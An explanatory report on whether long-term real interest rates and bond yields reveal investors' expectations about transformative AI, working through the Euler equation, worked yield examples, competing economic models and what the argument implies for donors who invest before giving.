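# Real interest rates as a signal of AI timelines, and what they mean for donors who invest

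## Real interest rates, bond yields and the origin of the argument

A real interest rate is the return on a loan after subtracting inflation. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates are evidence about when very powerful artificial intelligence will arrive. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer within a few decades, or to kill everyone, they would have little reason to save. Fewer people would lend, and borrowers would have to pay far more than they do. Other economists dispute most steps of this argument, including whether AI would push rates up at all. The argument matters to forecasters because people who trade bonds have money at stake, and to donors who invest because the same rate is what their money earns while they wait to give it.

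### Prices and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell on to somebody else. The simplest kind is a zero-coupon bond, which makes one payment, at maturity, and no interest payments before then. FINRA's *The One-Minute Guide to Zero Coupon Bonds* has the example of a buyer who pays $3,500 now and receives $10,000 in 20 years. The bond's yield is the annual return it pays if the buyer holds it to maturity, which here is the rate at which $3,500 grows into $10,000:

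(10,000 / 3,500)^(1/20) − 1 ≈ 5.4%

If investors become less willing to lend for 20 years and the price drops to $3,000, a new buyer earns 6.2% a year, because the final payment is still $10,000. If the price instead rises to $4,000, a new buyer earns only 4.7%. Price and yield move in opposite directions because the final payment never changes, so "yields rose" means the same thing as "bond prices fell".

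Most government bonds also pay regular interest, called the coupon, and the same logic applies to them. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, gives the example of a ten-year Treasury bond with a 3% coupon that costs $1,000. If market rates have risen to 4% after a year, the bond sells for about $925; if they have fallen to 2%, it sells for about $1,082. The same change in yield moves the price of a longer bond more. A 30-year zero-coupon bond loses about a quarter of its price when its yield goes from 2% to 3%. Anyone confident that long-term yields are several percentage points too low should therefore also believe that there is a lot of money to be made.

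### Nominal and real yields

The yields above are nominal, meaning they aren't adjusted for inflation. If consumer prices rise by 2% a year, the $10,000 at the end of 20 years will buy what about $6,700 buys today. The real yield is then roughly 5.4% minus 2%, or a little over 3%.

Nobody knows future inflation when they buy a bond, so the rate that matters for saving decisions is the nominal yield minus the inflation people expect. Most research has had to estimate that expectation with a statistical model. Chow and colleagues think these estimates are bad enough to explain the economist Tyler Cowen's joke that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong.

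They get around the problem by using bonds with built-in inflation protection. In the United States these are TIPS, Treasury bonds that the government first issued in 1997. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, they run for 5, 10 or 30 years, and the principal (the sum the government owes at the end) follows the Consumer Price Index. If prices rise by 20%, a principal of $1,000 becomes $1,200, and the fixed interest rate applies to the larger sum. Because the payments adjust for inflation, the yield on a TIPS is a real interest rate that anyone can look up. It can be negative, in which case buyers accept a small loss of purchasing power in return for safety.

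TIPS yields are imperfect measures of real interest rates. Investors may want a higher return because TIPS are harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds, and the Treasury never repays less than the original principal, which gives holders some insurance against deflation. Inflation-linked bonds are also fairly new, so Chow and colleagues could use American data only from 1999 and British data only from 1985. Growth in both countries over those periods stayed far below the rates AI forecasters have in mind.

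### Why a 30-year yield contains beliefs about 30 years

An investor can lend money for 30 years by buying a 30-year bond or by making a series of one-year loans. Suppose investors expected short-term real rates of 1% for the next fifteen years and 9% for the fifteen after that. Nobody would buy a 30-year bond with a real yield of 1%, because one-year loans would be expected to earn more. Leaving risk aside, the bond's real yield would have to be just under 5%, the compound average of the two periods. Beliefs about the 2040s can therefore affect bond prices today.

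The averaging also weakens the signal. If the 9% rates came only in the last five of the 30 years, the yield would be about 2.3%, which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary rise. Bond yields are therefore much more informative about a boom 10 years away than about one 25 years away.

Long-term yields also reflect risk. In Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 4*, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke splits a long-term yield into expected inflation, the expected path of short-term real rates, and a term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. TIPS yields largely exclude the inflation part but still include the term premium, which economists can only estimate. One estimate put it at 1.6 points of a 3.2% ten-year Treasury yield at the start of 2014. It also moves for reasons unrelated to growth. By another estimate,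 it fell by a total of about 1.1 points on the days when the Federal Reserve announced measures in its bond-buying programme after 2008. So a half-point change in a long-term yield is weak evidence by itself of what investors think of AI. The argument is mostly about changes on the scale of five points, which would be much stronger evidence.

### Transformative AI, timelines and efficient markets

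Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky coined the term to include systems that can't match every human ability. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define two cases. *Aligned* transformative AI, whose goals match human values, causes the world economy to grow by more than 30% a year. *Unaligned* AI causes human extinction. The 30% figure comes from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson and is about ten times the normal rate. At 30% growth, an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

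*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) defines transformative AI more loosely, as any AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, through consumption or through the risk of extinction. Evidence that investors expect transformative AI in this sense is not necessarily evidence that they expect 30% growth.

AI timelines are beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. When the argument first appeared, a common reference point was the forecast of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 put the median date at 2050 and in 2022 moved it to 2040. Surveys of machine learning researchers gave medians around 2060 for AI that outperforms people at every task, and economists tended to expect it even later.

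The last part of the argument is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably profit from that information. If a bond were obviously overpriced, traders would sell it until it no longer was. The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds. As Chow and colleagues put it, today's price is almost certainly wrong, but it is the best available guess, and nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower.

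### From a blog post to the Federal Reserve

The argument began in debates Basil Halperin had with friends in San Francisco who expected either untold prosperity or human extinction very soon. He recalls these debates in the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Share prices are a poor test of such beliefs, since prosperity might raise them and extinction would make shares worthless. Halperin thought interest rates were a better test because expecting either outcome should push them up.

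Chow and colleagues published this argument as *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who think about AI risk and where to give money. They pointed out that the American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had been below zero as recently as that March. In late 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. By contrast, a simple model with Cotra's timelines put the 30-year real rate about three percentage points higher than it would be without transformative AI.

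- Either timelines are long. Investors are good at pooling information, and low rates mean that transformative AI is unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years.
- Or markets are badly wrong. Investors are greatly underestimating how soon AI will arrive, and anyone who knows better can bet on rising rates, or borrow cheaply while rates are still low.

To show how large a mistake the second option requires, the post estimated what a three-point rise in yields would do to US government debt. Private investors held about $17 trillion of it, and each one-point rise would cut its value by about 4%, so three points would cut it by roughly $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would fall on bonds with over ten years to run, which is the source of the post's headline figure of $1 trillion "lying on the table". The figure does indicate the size of the mistake, but it is the combined loss of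 everyone who holds the bonds, and a single trader could collect only a tiny fraction of it.

The three favoured the first option. They wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years, and that forecasters should probably update towards later dates. They also called the argument one model among several that people ought to weigh. That seems right, because the dilemma assumes that the theory connecting AI to interest rates is correct. If AI could arrive soon without changing interest rates, timelines could be short and investors sensible even though rates are low. Much of the later work is about this third possibility.

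By November 2023 the post had become an academic paper. Chow and colleagues derived the result in several families of economic models, added professional forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries, and dropped the section of advice to traders and donors. They concluded that watching real interest rates is a promising way to forecast AI timelines, which is much milder than the post's claim that markets had decisively rejected short timelines. By January 2025, when Marginal Revolution discussed it in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, the paper had been retitled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Andrews and Farboodi date the latest version to June 2026.

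Halperin's position has changed little. In the March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, Halperin still claims that markets do not expect explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty. Readers of the original post could miss that the method is for ruling out extremes. Halperin concedes that growth of 5% a year would be astounding by recent standards but hard to detect in interest rates.

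Central banks are now discussing the question too. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) cites the paper and studies the natural rate, the short-term real rate that economists expect once temporary shocks have passed. It also describes a split among policymakers. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, because firms will want to invest more and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran expect AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep real rates lower for some time.

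### Why donors took an interest

The real interest rate is the return a donor earns on money not yet given. Over 30 years, $1 million grows to about $1.8 million in today's purchasing power at a real rate of 2% a year, and to about $5.7 million at 6%. The economist Philip Trammell had already made a case for "patient philanthropy", which means investing money now to give more later. A donor who cares equally about present and future people, and who can earn a positive real return, may do more good by waiting.

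Chow and colleagues argued that a donor who expects AI sooner than the market does should put less weight on the distant future than market rates imply, and so should give sooner, or even borrow to give. They called this "impatient philanthropy" and used funding AI safety work as their example.

Whether a donor should invest when real interest rates are high depends on why they are high. If investors fear extinction, the invested money may never help anyone. If everybody is about to become rich, the money will grow, but the people it could help may no longer need it much.

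### The kinds of evidence

Most of the theory starts from the Euler equation, which links the real rate to impatience, expected growth, uncertainty and the chance of not being alive. The predicted effect of AI on rates depends heavily on the details of the model, as two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca show. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he found that rates rise before AI arrives because households compete to build up wealth, which will determine their share of automated labour. In his 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to near zero.

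Historical data can show whether real rates have followed expected growth across countries and whether people who expect to die sooner save less, but not what happens at 30% growth, which no country in the data has had. The level of yields is the most direct evidence but also the easiest to misread, because government debt and central bank policy also affect it. Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% in March 2026, which is high for this century but within historical norms.

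Event studies try to isolate the effect of AI by testing whether prices move unusually around the dates of AI news. Their results fit poorly with the simple version of the argument. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell around them, at some maturities by more than ten basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). Christensen and Rudebusch found that their estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around AI news, in a period when the natural rate rose overall.

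Donor models take a rate of return as an input and calculate how much a donor should give each year and how much to keep invested, given how fast good opportunities disappear and the chance that the money will never do any good.

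## Theory: why expected growth or extinction should raise long-term real rates

The Euler equation describes a person who can spend a dollar now or lend it and spend the proceeds next year. She should lend more if lending is the better deal, and less if spending is, until the last dollar is worth the same to her either way. The real interest rate at which that happens depends on how impatient she is, how rich she expects to be and whether she expects to be alive. Beliefs about AI affect bond yields through those two expectations.

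### Deriving the Euler equation

Suppose she spends C₀ this year and C₁ next year, both adjusted for inflation. Economists write u′(C) for the value of one extra dollar to someone who already spends C. They assume this value falls as C rises, because an extra $100 matters more to someone who lives on $20,000 a year than to someone who lives on $200,000.

If she lends a dollar, she gives up u′(C₀) today. At a real rate r, the dollar grows to e^r dollars in a year. (This is continuous compounding, where interest accrues at every instant instead of once a year. It makes the algebra simpler and barely changes small rates: 3% becomes 3.05%.) Each of those dollars will be worth u′(C₁) to her. But she is impatient, so she multiplies next year's benefits by e^(−ρ), and the chance that humanity survives the year is e^(−δ), which for small risks is about 1 − δ. She is content when the cost equals the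 expected benefit:

u′(C₀) = e^(r − ρ − δ) × E[u′(C₁)]

The E stands for an average over everything that might happen to her spending. To get a formula for r, we need to know how fast u′ falls. The usual assumption is u′(C) = C^(−η). Doubling her spending then halves the value of an extra dollar if η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

If her spending is certain to grow at rate g, an extra dollar next year is worth e^(−ηg) times what it is worth today. Substituting this in and taking logarithms gives

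r = ρ + ηg + δ

which, without the extinction term, is what economists call the Ramsey rule. Take ρ = 1% and η = 1, and suppose she spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $51,000 next year. An extra dollar will be worth about 2% less to her by then, and her impatience takes off another 1%, so she will lend only at 3% or more. If she expects to spend $65,000, the extra dollar loses 23% of its value, and she needs an interest rate of about 31% to make up for it. Chow and colleagues use the same 31% as their benchmark for an economy growing at 30% a year.

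Adding uncertainty takes one more step. Suppose the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ. The average of u′(C₁)/u′(C₀) is then e^(−ηg + ½η²σ²), and the equation becomes

r = ρ + ηg + δ − ½η²σ²

### What each term does

η is the number that economists argue about most. Its inverse is called the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, and Chow and colleagues report that calibrations usually put this elasticity between 0.2 and 2, which means an η between 0.5 and 5. At 30% growth, the Ramsey rule then gives a real rate anywhere from 16% to 151%. That's an absurdly wide range, but even the bottom of it is more than three times the highest real rate in the data they collected for the original post, which never went above 5%.

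The extinction term does not depend on η. Chow and colleagues give the example of somebody who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct next year, and who otherwise expects the same income as now. If the market rate is 0%, borrowing $10 costs her only $5 in expectation, because half the time nobody will be around to collect. She stops wanting to borrow only when the rate reaches 100%. For small risks the effect is roughly one for one, so an extra 1% annual chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate. An ordinary risk of death also raises the rate, but by less, because people also save for their children, who would not survive an extinction.

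Growth and extinction therefore look much the same to a lender. Andrews and Farboodi formalize this with the stochastic discount factor, which is what investors would pay now for a dollar in a particular future situation. It is zero after human extinction, because nobody can use the dollar, and in a "post-scarcity" economy, because everyone can already consume as much as they like. A bond that pays out only in these two situations is worthless today, and nobody can tell from its price which situation investors had in mind. High real rates could mean that investors are very hopeful, very frightened or some of each.

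Uncertainty lowers the real rate because people save as a precaution, and this effect can make the rate negative even when expected growth is positive. Suppose spending is 100 today and will be either 160 or 60 next year, with equal chances. Expected growth is 10%. But with η = 1, an extra dollar would be worth 0.63 times as much as today in the good case and 1.67 times as much in the bad case, or 1.15 times as much on average. Even someone with no impatience would accept a real rate of about −13% to have more money in the bad case. The interest rate depends on how much people expect to need the money, and average growth is only a rough guide to that.

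By the same reasoning, a catastrophe that people survive has the opposite effect from extinction. If a disaster makes everyone poorer and government bonds still pay, those payments are worth more than usual, so the risk of disaster makes bonds attractive and lowers their yields. An investor who fears that AI will cause a depression should therefore want to hold more safe bonds, not fewer as they should if they fear extinction.

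The size of the uncertainty term depends on how much AI widens the range of outcomes. With η = 1, the term is a negligible 0.02 percentage points if the standard deviation is 2%, but 4.5 points if it is 30%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, from a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes a model of AI booms in which people save heavily because they don't know whether a boom will come, and interest rates rise only moderately. It contrasts this with the 2026 version of the paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, where the effect on rates is large.

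### From one saver to the whole economy

So far the equation describes one person who takes the interest rate as given. If only she becomes more optimistic, she borrows more and the rate doesn't change. But if everyone becomes more optimistic, they all want to borrow and spend more this year, which they can't do because this year's output is limited. The rate has to rise until people want to consume no more than is available.

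Chow and colleagues use the simplest case, assuming that the path of consumption doesn't change and only the interest rate adjusts. In a real economy, people can let machines and buildings wear out and spend the replacement money on consumption instead. Consumption then jumps immediately and grows more slowly afterwards, which lowers g in the equation, so rates rise by less at first and catch up as capital gets scarcer. I expect this to matter more for extinction than for growth, because firms that expect the world to end have less reason to borrow and invest.

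Expected growth raises rates through the demand for loans as well as the supply. Firms that expect AI to be very productive borrow to build data centres and so compete for the savings that remain. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin cites Meta's bond issue of about $27 billion and thinks such borrowing is probably already raising interest rates. This makes a small rise in rates harder to interpret, because a company may borrow for data centres when it expects good profits over five years, even if neither it nor its lenders believe in 30% growth.

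The link between growth and rates also doesn't depend on treating the whole economy as a single immortal household. Chow and colleagues go through several alternatives:

- If people can't fully insure themselves against losing their income, they save more and the rate is lower at every growth rate. In the benchmark version of such a model, an extra point of growth still raises the rate by η points.
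- If the economy consists of overlapping generations, each living for two periods with η = 1, an extra point of growth still adds one point to the rate.
- If people's attitude to risk is separate from their wish to smooth spending over time, the second of these determines how growth affects rates.

The relationship depends on the time horizon. Over a year or two, rates mostly affect growth rather than the reverse. Prices and wages adjust slowly, so a central bank that sets rates too high causes a slump. Someone looking at short-term rates could easily conclude that high rates go with low growth. Once prices have had time to adjust, higher expected growth raises rates, so the argument is about bonds of ten years or more.

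According to Christensen and Rudebusch, the June 2026 version of the paper still makes the original claim about growth and extinction. Exceptions include models where people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, where new goods keep extra money valuable, or where the gains go to people other than those who buy safe bonds.

### Why interest rates and not share prices

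Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look for beliefs about AI in government bonds rather than in the shares of companies that make AI chips. In an appendix to the original post, they call it futile to try to extract AI timelines from share prices.

Their main reason, which was also Halperin's starting point, is that prosperity and extinction can move share prices in opposite directions. An investor who expects one or the other very soon might therefore pay about the same for a share as someone who expects neither.

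Their other reasons apply even if AI goes well. The companies that build it may not keep the profits. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns at the time, and a government might nationalise a company with technology this powerful. The winner might also be a private company that isn't in any share index.

The most interesting reason is that growth itself may lower share prices. A share is a claim on future dividends, and the same high interest rates that make bonds cheap also reduce the present value of those dividends. Consider a share whose dividend D grows with the economy forever. The standard formula for its price is D/(r − g). Leaving out extinction and uncertainty and substituting r = ρ + ηg gives

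share price = D / (ρ + (η − 1)g)

With η = 1, growth cancels out, so faster growth doesn't change the price. With η = 2 and ρ = 1%, the share costs about 33 times its dividend when growth is 2%, but only about 3 times when growth is 30%. With η below 1, faster growth raises the price. Extinction risk lowers the price whatever η is, because it adds δ to the denominator. With η = 1 and ρ = 1%, a 1% annual chance of extinction halves the price.

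So share prices fall on news of faster growth if η is greater than 1, or equivalently if the elasticity of substitution is less than 1. Both the appendix and the November 2023 paper state this condition backwards. The paper still correctly concludes, from a cited elasticity estimate of 0.1, that share prices would fall strongly.

I find the argument convincing for the stock market as a whole and less so for individual companies. One commenter on the appendix pointed out that chipmakers are mostly public companies that newcomers struggle to displace, and that what matters is how their shares perform relative to others. Interest rates affect both, so comparing them removes much of the discounting problem. The commenter added that Nvidia had risen about 161% in less than a year. Relative prices like these are decent evidence that investors expect AI to be profitable, but they don't show that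 investors expect much faster economic growth, because a company can become extremely profitable in an economy growing at 3%.

Andrews and Farboodi choose bonds for a related reason. A share price can move because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently, and the price alone doesn't show which. The payment on a safe bond is fixed, so its price moves only when investors value future money differently. According to Windfall Trust, the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper also finds an ambiguous effect on the equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe bonds.

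### A worked example with uncertain arrival

The 31% benchmark assumes everyone is certain that 30% growth will start immediately. Nobody believes this, so it is more useful to estimate how a 30-year yield responds when investors think AI might arrive in ten years. The estimates below are this report's own and don't come from the papers.

Let ρ = 1% and η = 1, with continuous compounding throughout. Ordinary growth is 2%, so the real rate without AI is 3%. If AI arrives, growth jumps to 30% at the end of year 10 and stays there. For a bond that matures in year 30, certain arrival means ten years at 3% and twenty years at 31%:

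(10 × 3% + 20 × 31%) / 30 ≈ 21.7%

A zero-coupon bond that pays $100 in year 30 would then cost 15 cents today. If AI is certain not to arrive, the same bond costs $40.66. When investors are unsure, the price is the average of these two, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and that price determines the yield.

| Chance that AI arrives in year 10 | Price today of $100 in year 30 | 30-year yield |
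|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $36.61 | 3.35% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $4.20 | 10.6% |
| 99% | $0.56 | 17.3% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

An even chance of AI raises the bond's yield only from 3% to 5.3%, well below 12.3%, the midpoint between the yield without AI (3%) and the yield if AI is certain (21.7%). This is because investors price the bond by averaging what it is worth to them in each scenario, and more than 99% of the $20.40 price comes from the scenario without AI. If AI does arrive, the average person in year 30 is about 490 times richer than today, so an extra $100 is worth very little to them. The possibility of AI therefore roughly halves the bond's price, which over 30 years adds only 2.3 points a year to the yield.

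This also means that most of the rise in yields comes only when investors are nearly certain. Raising the probability from 0% to 50% adds 2.3 percentage points to yields, going from 50% to 90% adds 5.3, and going from 90% to 100% adds 11.1. An investor who sees a 10% chance of an ordinary future still has a good reason to own bonds.

The formula with the −½η²σ² term doesn't work for this example. At even odds, plugging in the average and spread of growth over the 30 years gives a yield of about −0.7%. The formula assumes that growth follows a bell curve, and a bell curve wide enough to include a 490-fold increase in consumption also includes a substantial chance of economic collapse, which would make bonds extremely valuable. This example has only two possible futures, and neither is a collapse, so one has to average the two bond prices directly.

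### The most that a given probability can add

The example is a special case of a simple bound. Let p be the chance that AI arrives within h years, P₀ the price of an h-year bond if it doesn't, and P₁ the price if it does. Then

P = (1 − p)P₀ + pP₁

Since a bond can't be worth less than nothing, P₁ is at least zero and P is at least (1 − p)P₀. The yield y is −ln(P)/h, so writing y₀ for the yield without AI gives

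y ≤ y₀ − ln(1 − p)/h

A probability p of arrival within h years can therefore add at most −ln(1 − p)/h to the yield. For a 30-year bond, this maximum is 0.35 percentage points at a 10% chance, 2.3 points at 50% and 7.7 points at 90%. The yield rises by the maximum if the bond is worthless whenever AI arrives, as it would be if AI caused extinction before the bond matured. The growth scenario in the table comes very close, adding 7.6 points at a 90% chance and almost exactly the maximum at 10% and 50%.

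η doesn't appear in the bound, and growth doesn't either. This makes two of the big disagreements less important than they look. At a 50% chance, lowering η from 1 to 0.5 reduces the effect on the 30-year yield only from 2.3 points to 2.1. If AI makes people ten times richer by year 30 instead of 490 times, the effect is still about 1.8 points. Once people are much richer, the bond is already worth so little to them that further growth hardly matters. Sceptics who doubt that an economy could grow at 30% for twenty years may well be right, but the predicted yield doesn't depend much on it.

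By the same bound, if beliefs about AI have raised the 30-year yield by one point, investors must think there is at least a 26% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. A five-point rise would imply at least a 78% chance. Large rises are therefore strong evidence that investors take AI seriously, provided that beliefs about AI caused them. Still, most investors could expect transformative AI within 30 years without long-term yields reaching historically unusual levels.

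The inference from low yields is weaker. The bound comes from setting P₁ to zero, and the actual rise will be smaller if the bond keeps some of its value when AI arrives. In Maresca's model, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, the investors who set bond prices may lose from AI even as the economy booms, so P₁ could be greater than P₀. Low yields are evidence of a low p only for someone who thinks AI would make most bondholders either much richer or dead. Also, y₀ can't be observed directly, and it changes over time. If investors start to expect ten years of falling population and weak innovation in the world without AI, y₀ falls and can hide a rise in p.

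### Shorter bonds and nearer arrival

Because the bound divides by h, the same probability can add three times as much to a 10-year yield as to a 30-year yield, provided AI arrives early enough to make a difference before the bond matures. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving in year 5, the 10-year bond costs $74.08 in the scenario without AI and $18.27 in the scenario with it. The average price is $46.18, which gives a yield of about 7.7%. The table uses the same assumptions to compare three arrival dates, each with a 50% chance.

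| Maturity of the bond | AI in year 5 | AI in year 10 | AI in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 7.7% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20 years | 6.4% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| 30 years | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.1% |

The 30-year yield is nearly the same in all three columns because, at even odds, the scenario without AI mostly determines the bond's price, and that scenario is the same in every column. The yield therefore depends on whether investors expect AI before the bond matures, and very little on when they expect it. If arrival were certain, moving it from year 10 to year 20 would lower the 30-year yield from 21.7% to 12.3%.

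Learning about timing requires comparing yields across maturities. An investor who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving in year 5 should expect 10-year bonds to yield much more than 5-year bonds and also more than 30-year bonds. This hump is unusual, and a general rise in rates, such as one caused by government debt, wouldn't obviously produce it. Actual investors would spread their probability over many years, which smooths out the hump, but people with very short timelines should still pay more attention to 10-year yields than to 30-year ones.

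### Comparison with the published calibrations

In their original post, Chow and colleagues work through a more detailed version of this exercise. They assume that growth is 1.8% until AI arrives, which can happen in any year. AI then has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30%. They also use ρ = 1% and η = 1, so their rate without AI is 2.8%. Their baseline timeline follows Cotra, with the chance that AI arrives in a given year set at 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052.

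The second and fourth columns below are this report's own calculations from the post's assumptions. The ceilings are the bound converted to annual compounding, which makes them slightly higher and fits the post's figures better.

| Timeline in the post | Implied chance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
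| Cotra (about 45% by 2043) | 63% | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 87.5% | 6.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 points | 15.3 points |

The calibrated figures are all fairly close to the ceiling. They fall short of it mainly because AI can arrive shortly before the bond matures, leaving people little time to get much richer. The ceiling also explains why, in the post, raising the chance that AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Aligned and misaligned AI both make the bond nearly worthless, so the rate depends little on which one investors expect. The 6.3% is the ceiling itself, because if misalignment is certain, the bond pays nobody in any scenario where AI arrives.

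The post also considers a 20% chance that growth stops altogether by 2053. With that risk included, Cotra's timelines raise the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points instead of 3.1. The risk removes about a third of the effect because bonds are worth most in the scenario where people are poorest. Investors who believe in AI could therefore still accept low yields if they also worry about a bad outcome such as stagnation.

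The post's verdict on timelines of under ten years rests on the last two rows of the table, which assume that the annual probability of AI arriving stays constant. A 50% chance by 2027 adds 13 points only because, under this assumption, AI is 98% likely to arrive within 30 years. Suppose an investor instead gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and thinks that, if it doesn't, the current approach has failed and nothing will happen for decades. This investor's median timeline, the usual measure, is just as short, but the predicted rise in the 30-year yield is only about 2.3 points. The 30-year yield mostly measures the probability that AI still hasn't arrived after 30 years, and people with the same median date can disagree widely about that.

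## Theory: models in which advanced AI leaves rates flat or lowers them

The basic argument predicts high interest rates because a bond's owner will be either much richer or dead once AI arrives, and the bond will be worth little to her in either case. This assumes that bond buyers share in the boom, that they value wealth only for what it buys, and that a Treasury bond is equally safe regardless of growth. Economists have built models that drop each of these assumptions. Three of the models could explain the fall in long-term yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around AI releases, though they differ a lot in how much growth is compatible with lower yields. A fourth model, which also changes who gains from AI, predicts even higher rates than the basic argument does.

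### A race to own capital

In the 2025 paper, Maresca starts from the model of Chow and colleagues and changes who earns the wages after AI arrives. AI takes over all human work, and the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives:

share of AI labour ∝ (own capital / average capital)^λ

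If λ = 0, every household gets the same share of AI labour, and the model is equivalent to the original one without extinction. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. Growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% when AI arrives, and households are unsure only about the date. Maresca uses two sets of timelines, one based on Cotra's forecasts and one on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Metaculus timelines put more weight on the next few years.

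| | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| λ = 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| λ = 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

AI probably won't arrive within a year, so expected growth alone hardly affects one-year rates, but the race more than triples them. Every household cuts its spending to buy capital and get ahead of the others, but nobody gets ahead because they all do it. Maresca compares the outcome to a prisoner's dilemma. Households start out saving about 80% of output, and their consumption then recovers quickly from a very low base. The Euler equation for bonds still holds. With η = 1, a one-year rate of 9.85% corresponds to consumption growth of roughly 9% in the first year, and that growth comes from households cutting back today.

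The result also depends on assuming that capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour but bonds don't, so a rich shareholder gets control of AI and an equally rich bondholder does not. Anyone who lends money gives up the chance to buy capital with it, and wants a higher interest rate to compensate. If bonds counted equally, they would have to earn the same return as capital. That return falls as everyone accumulates more capital, so interest rates would fall too.

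Maresca calls the 80% saving rate "admittedly extreme" and expects real-world frictions to moderate it. There is no sign so far of even a small rise in saving. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* (2026), the US personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI caught the public's attention and is now near historic lows. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour, which makes competition for it zero-sum. If people could pay for more data centres and run more AI workers after advanced AI arrived, being rich when it arrived would matter much less. Maresca leaves that case to future research.

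### Booms that leave bond buyers behind

Maresca's 2026 paper drops the assumption that all households are alike, and in its model the safe rate falls to near zero despite 11% growth. According to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20% and yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly. Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism as wealth shifting from households that set the price of safe bonds to households that hold risky assets.

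The zero-coupon bond in the earlier example pays $100 in year 30 and costs $40.66 if AI never arrives. If AI were certain to arrive and halve its buyers' consumption in year 30, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them then (with η = 1), so the bond would cost about $81. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving, the price is about $61 and the yield is 1.65%, compared with 3% without AI. In the earlier example, where everyone shared in the boom, the same odds raised the yield to 5.3%.

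The two papers reach opposite conclusions mainly because bonds serve different purposes in them. In the 2025 model, every household shares equally in the growth, so nobody needs protection from AI, and bonds are a worse way to compete than capital. In the 2026 model, safe bonds insure people against being left behind by AI.

The winners, who own AI shares and expect to become rich, should want to borrow now, and the losers should be happy to lend to them, which would raise the safe rate for everybody. The rate can stay near zero only if something stops the winners from borrowing, or if their own prospects are so risky that they want safe assets too. The huge equity premium suggests that risk matters a great deal in Maresca's result. The premium also makes the model easier to test, because this mechanism would be a poor explanation if the safe rate fell while investors expected only ordinary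 returns on shares.

Risk can offset much of growth's effect on the safe rate, even when that rate doesn't fall. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. If growth were certain to rise from 2% to 7%, the safe rate would rise by about five percentage points, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. In their model, it rises by only about half a point, and the equity premium rises by about three points.

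*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) presents a simpler version of the displacement story, with equations that are easy to work with. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. His preface lists several of its errors, including a proposition about blocking AI development that is false as stated. The pricing equations used here are standard and don't depend on that proposition.

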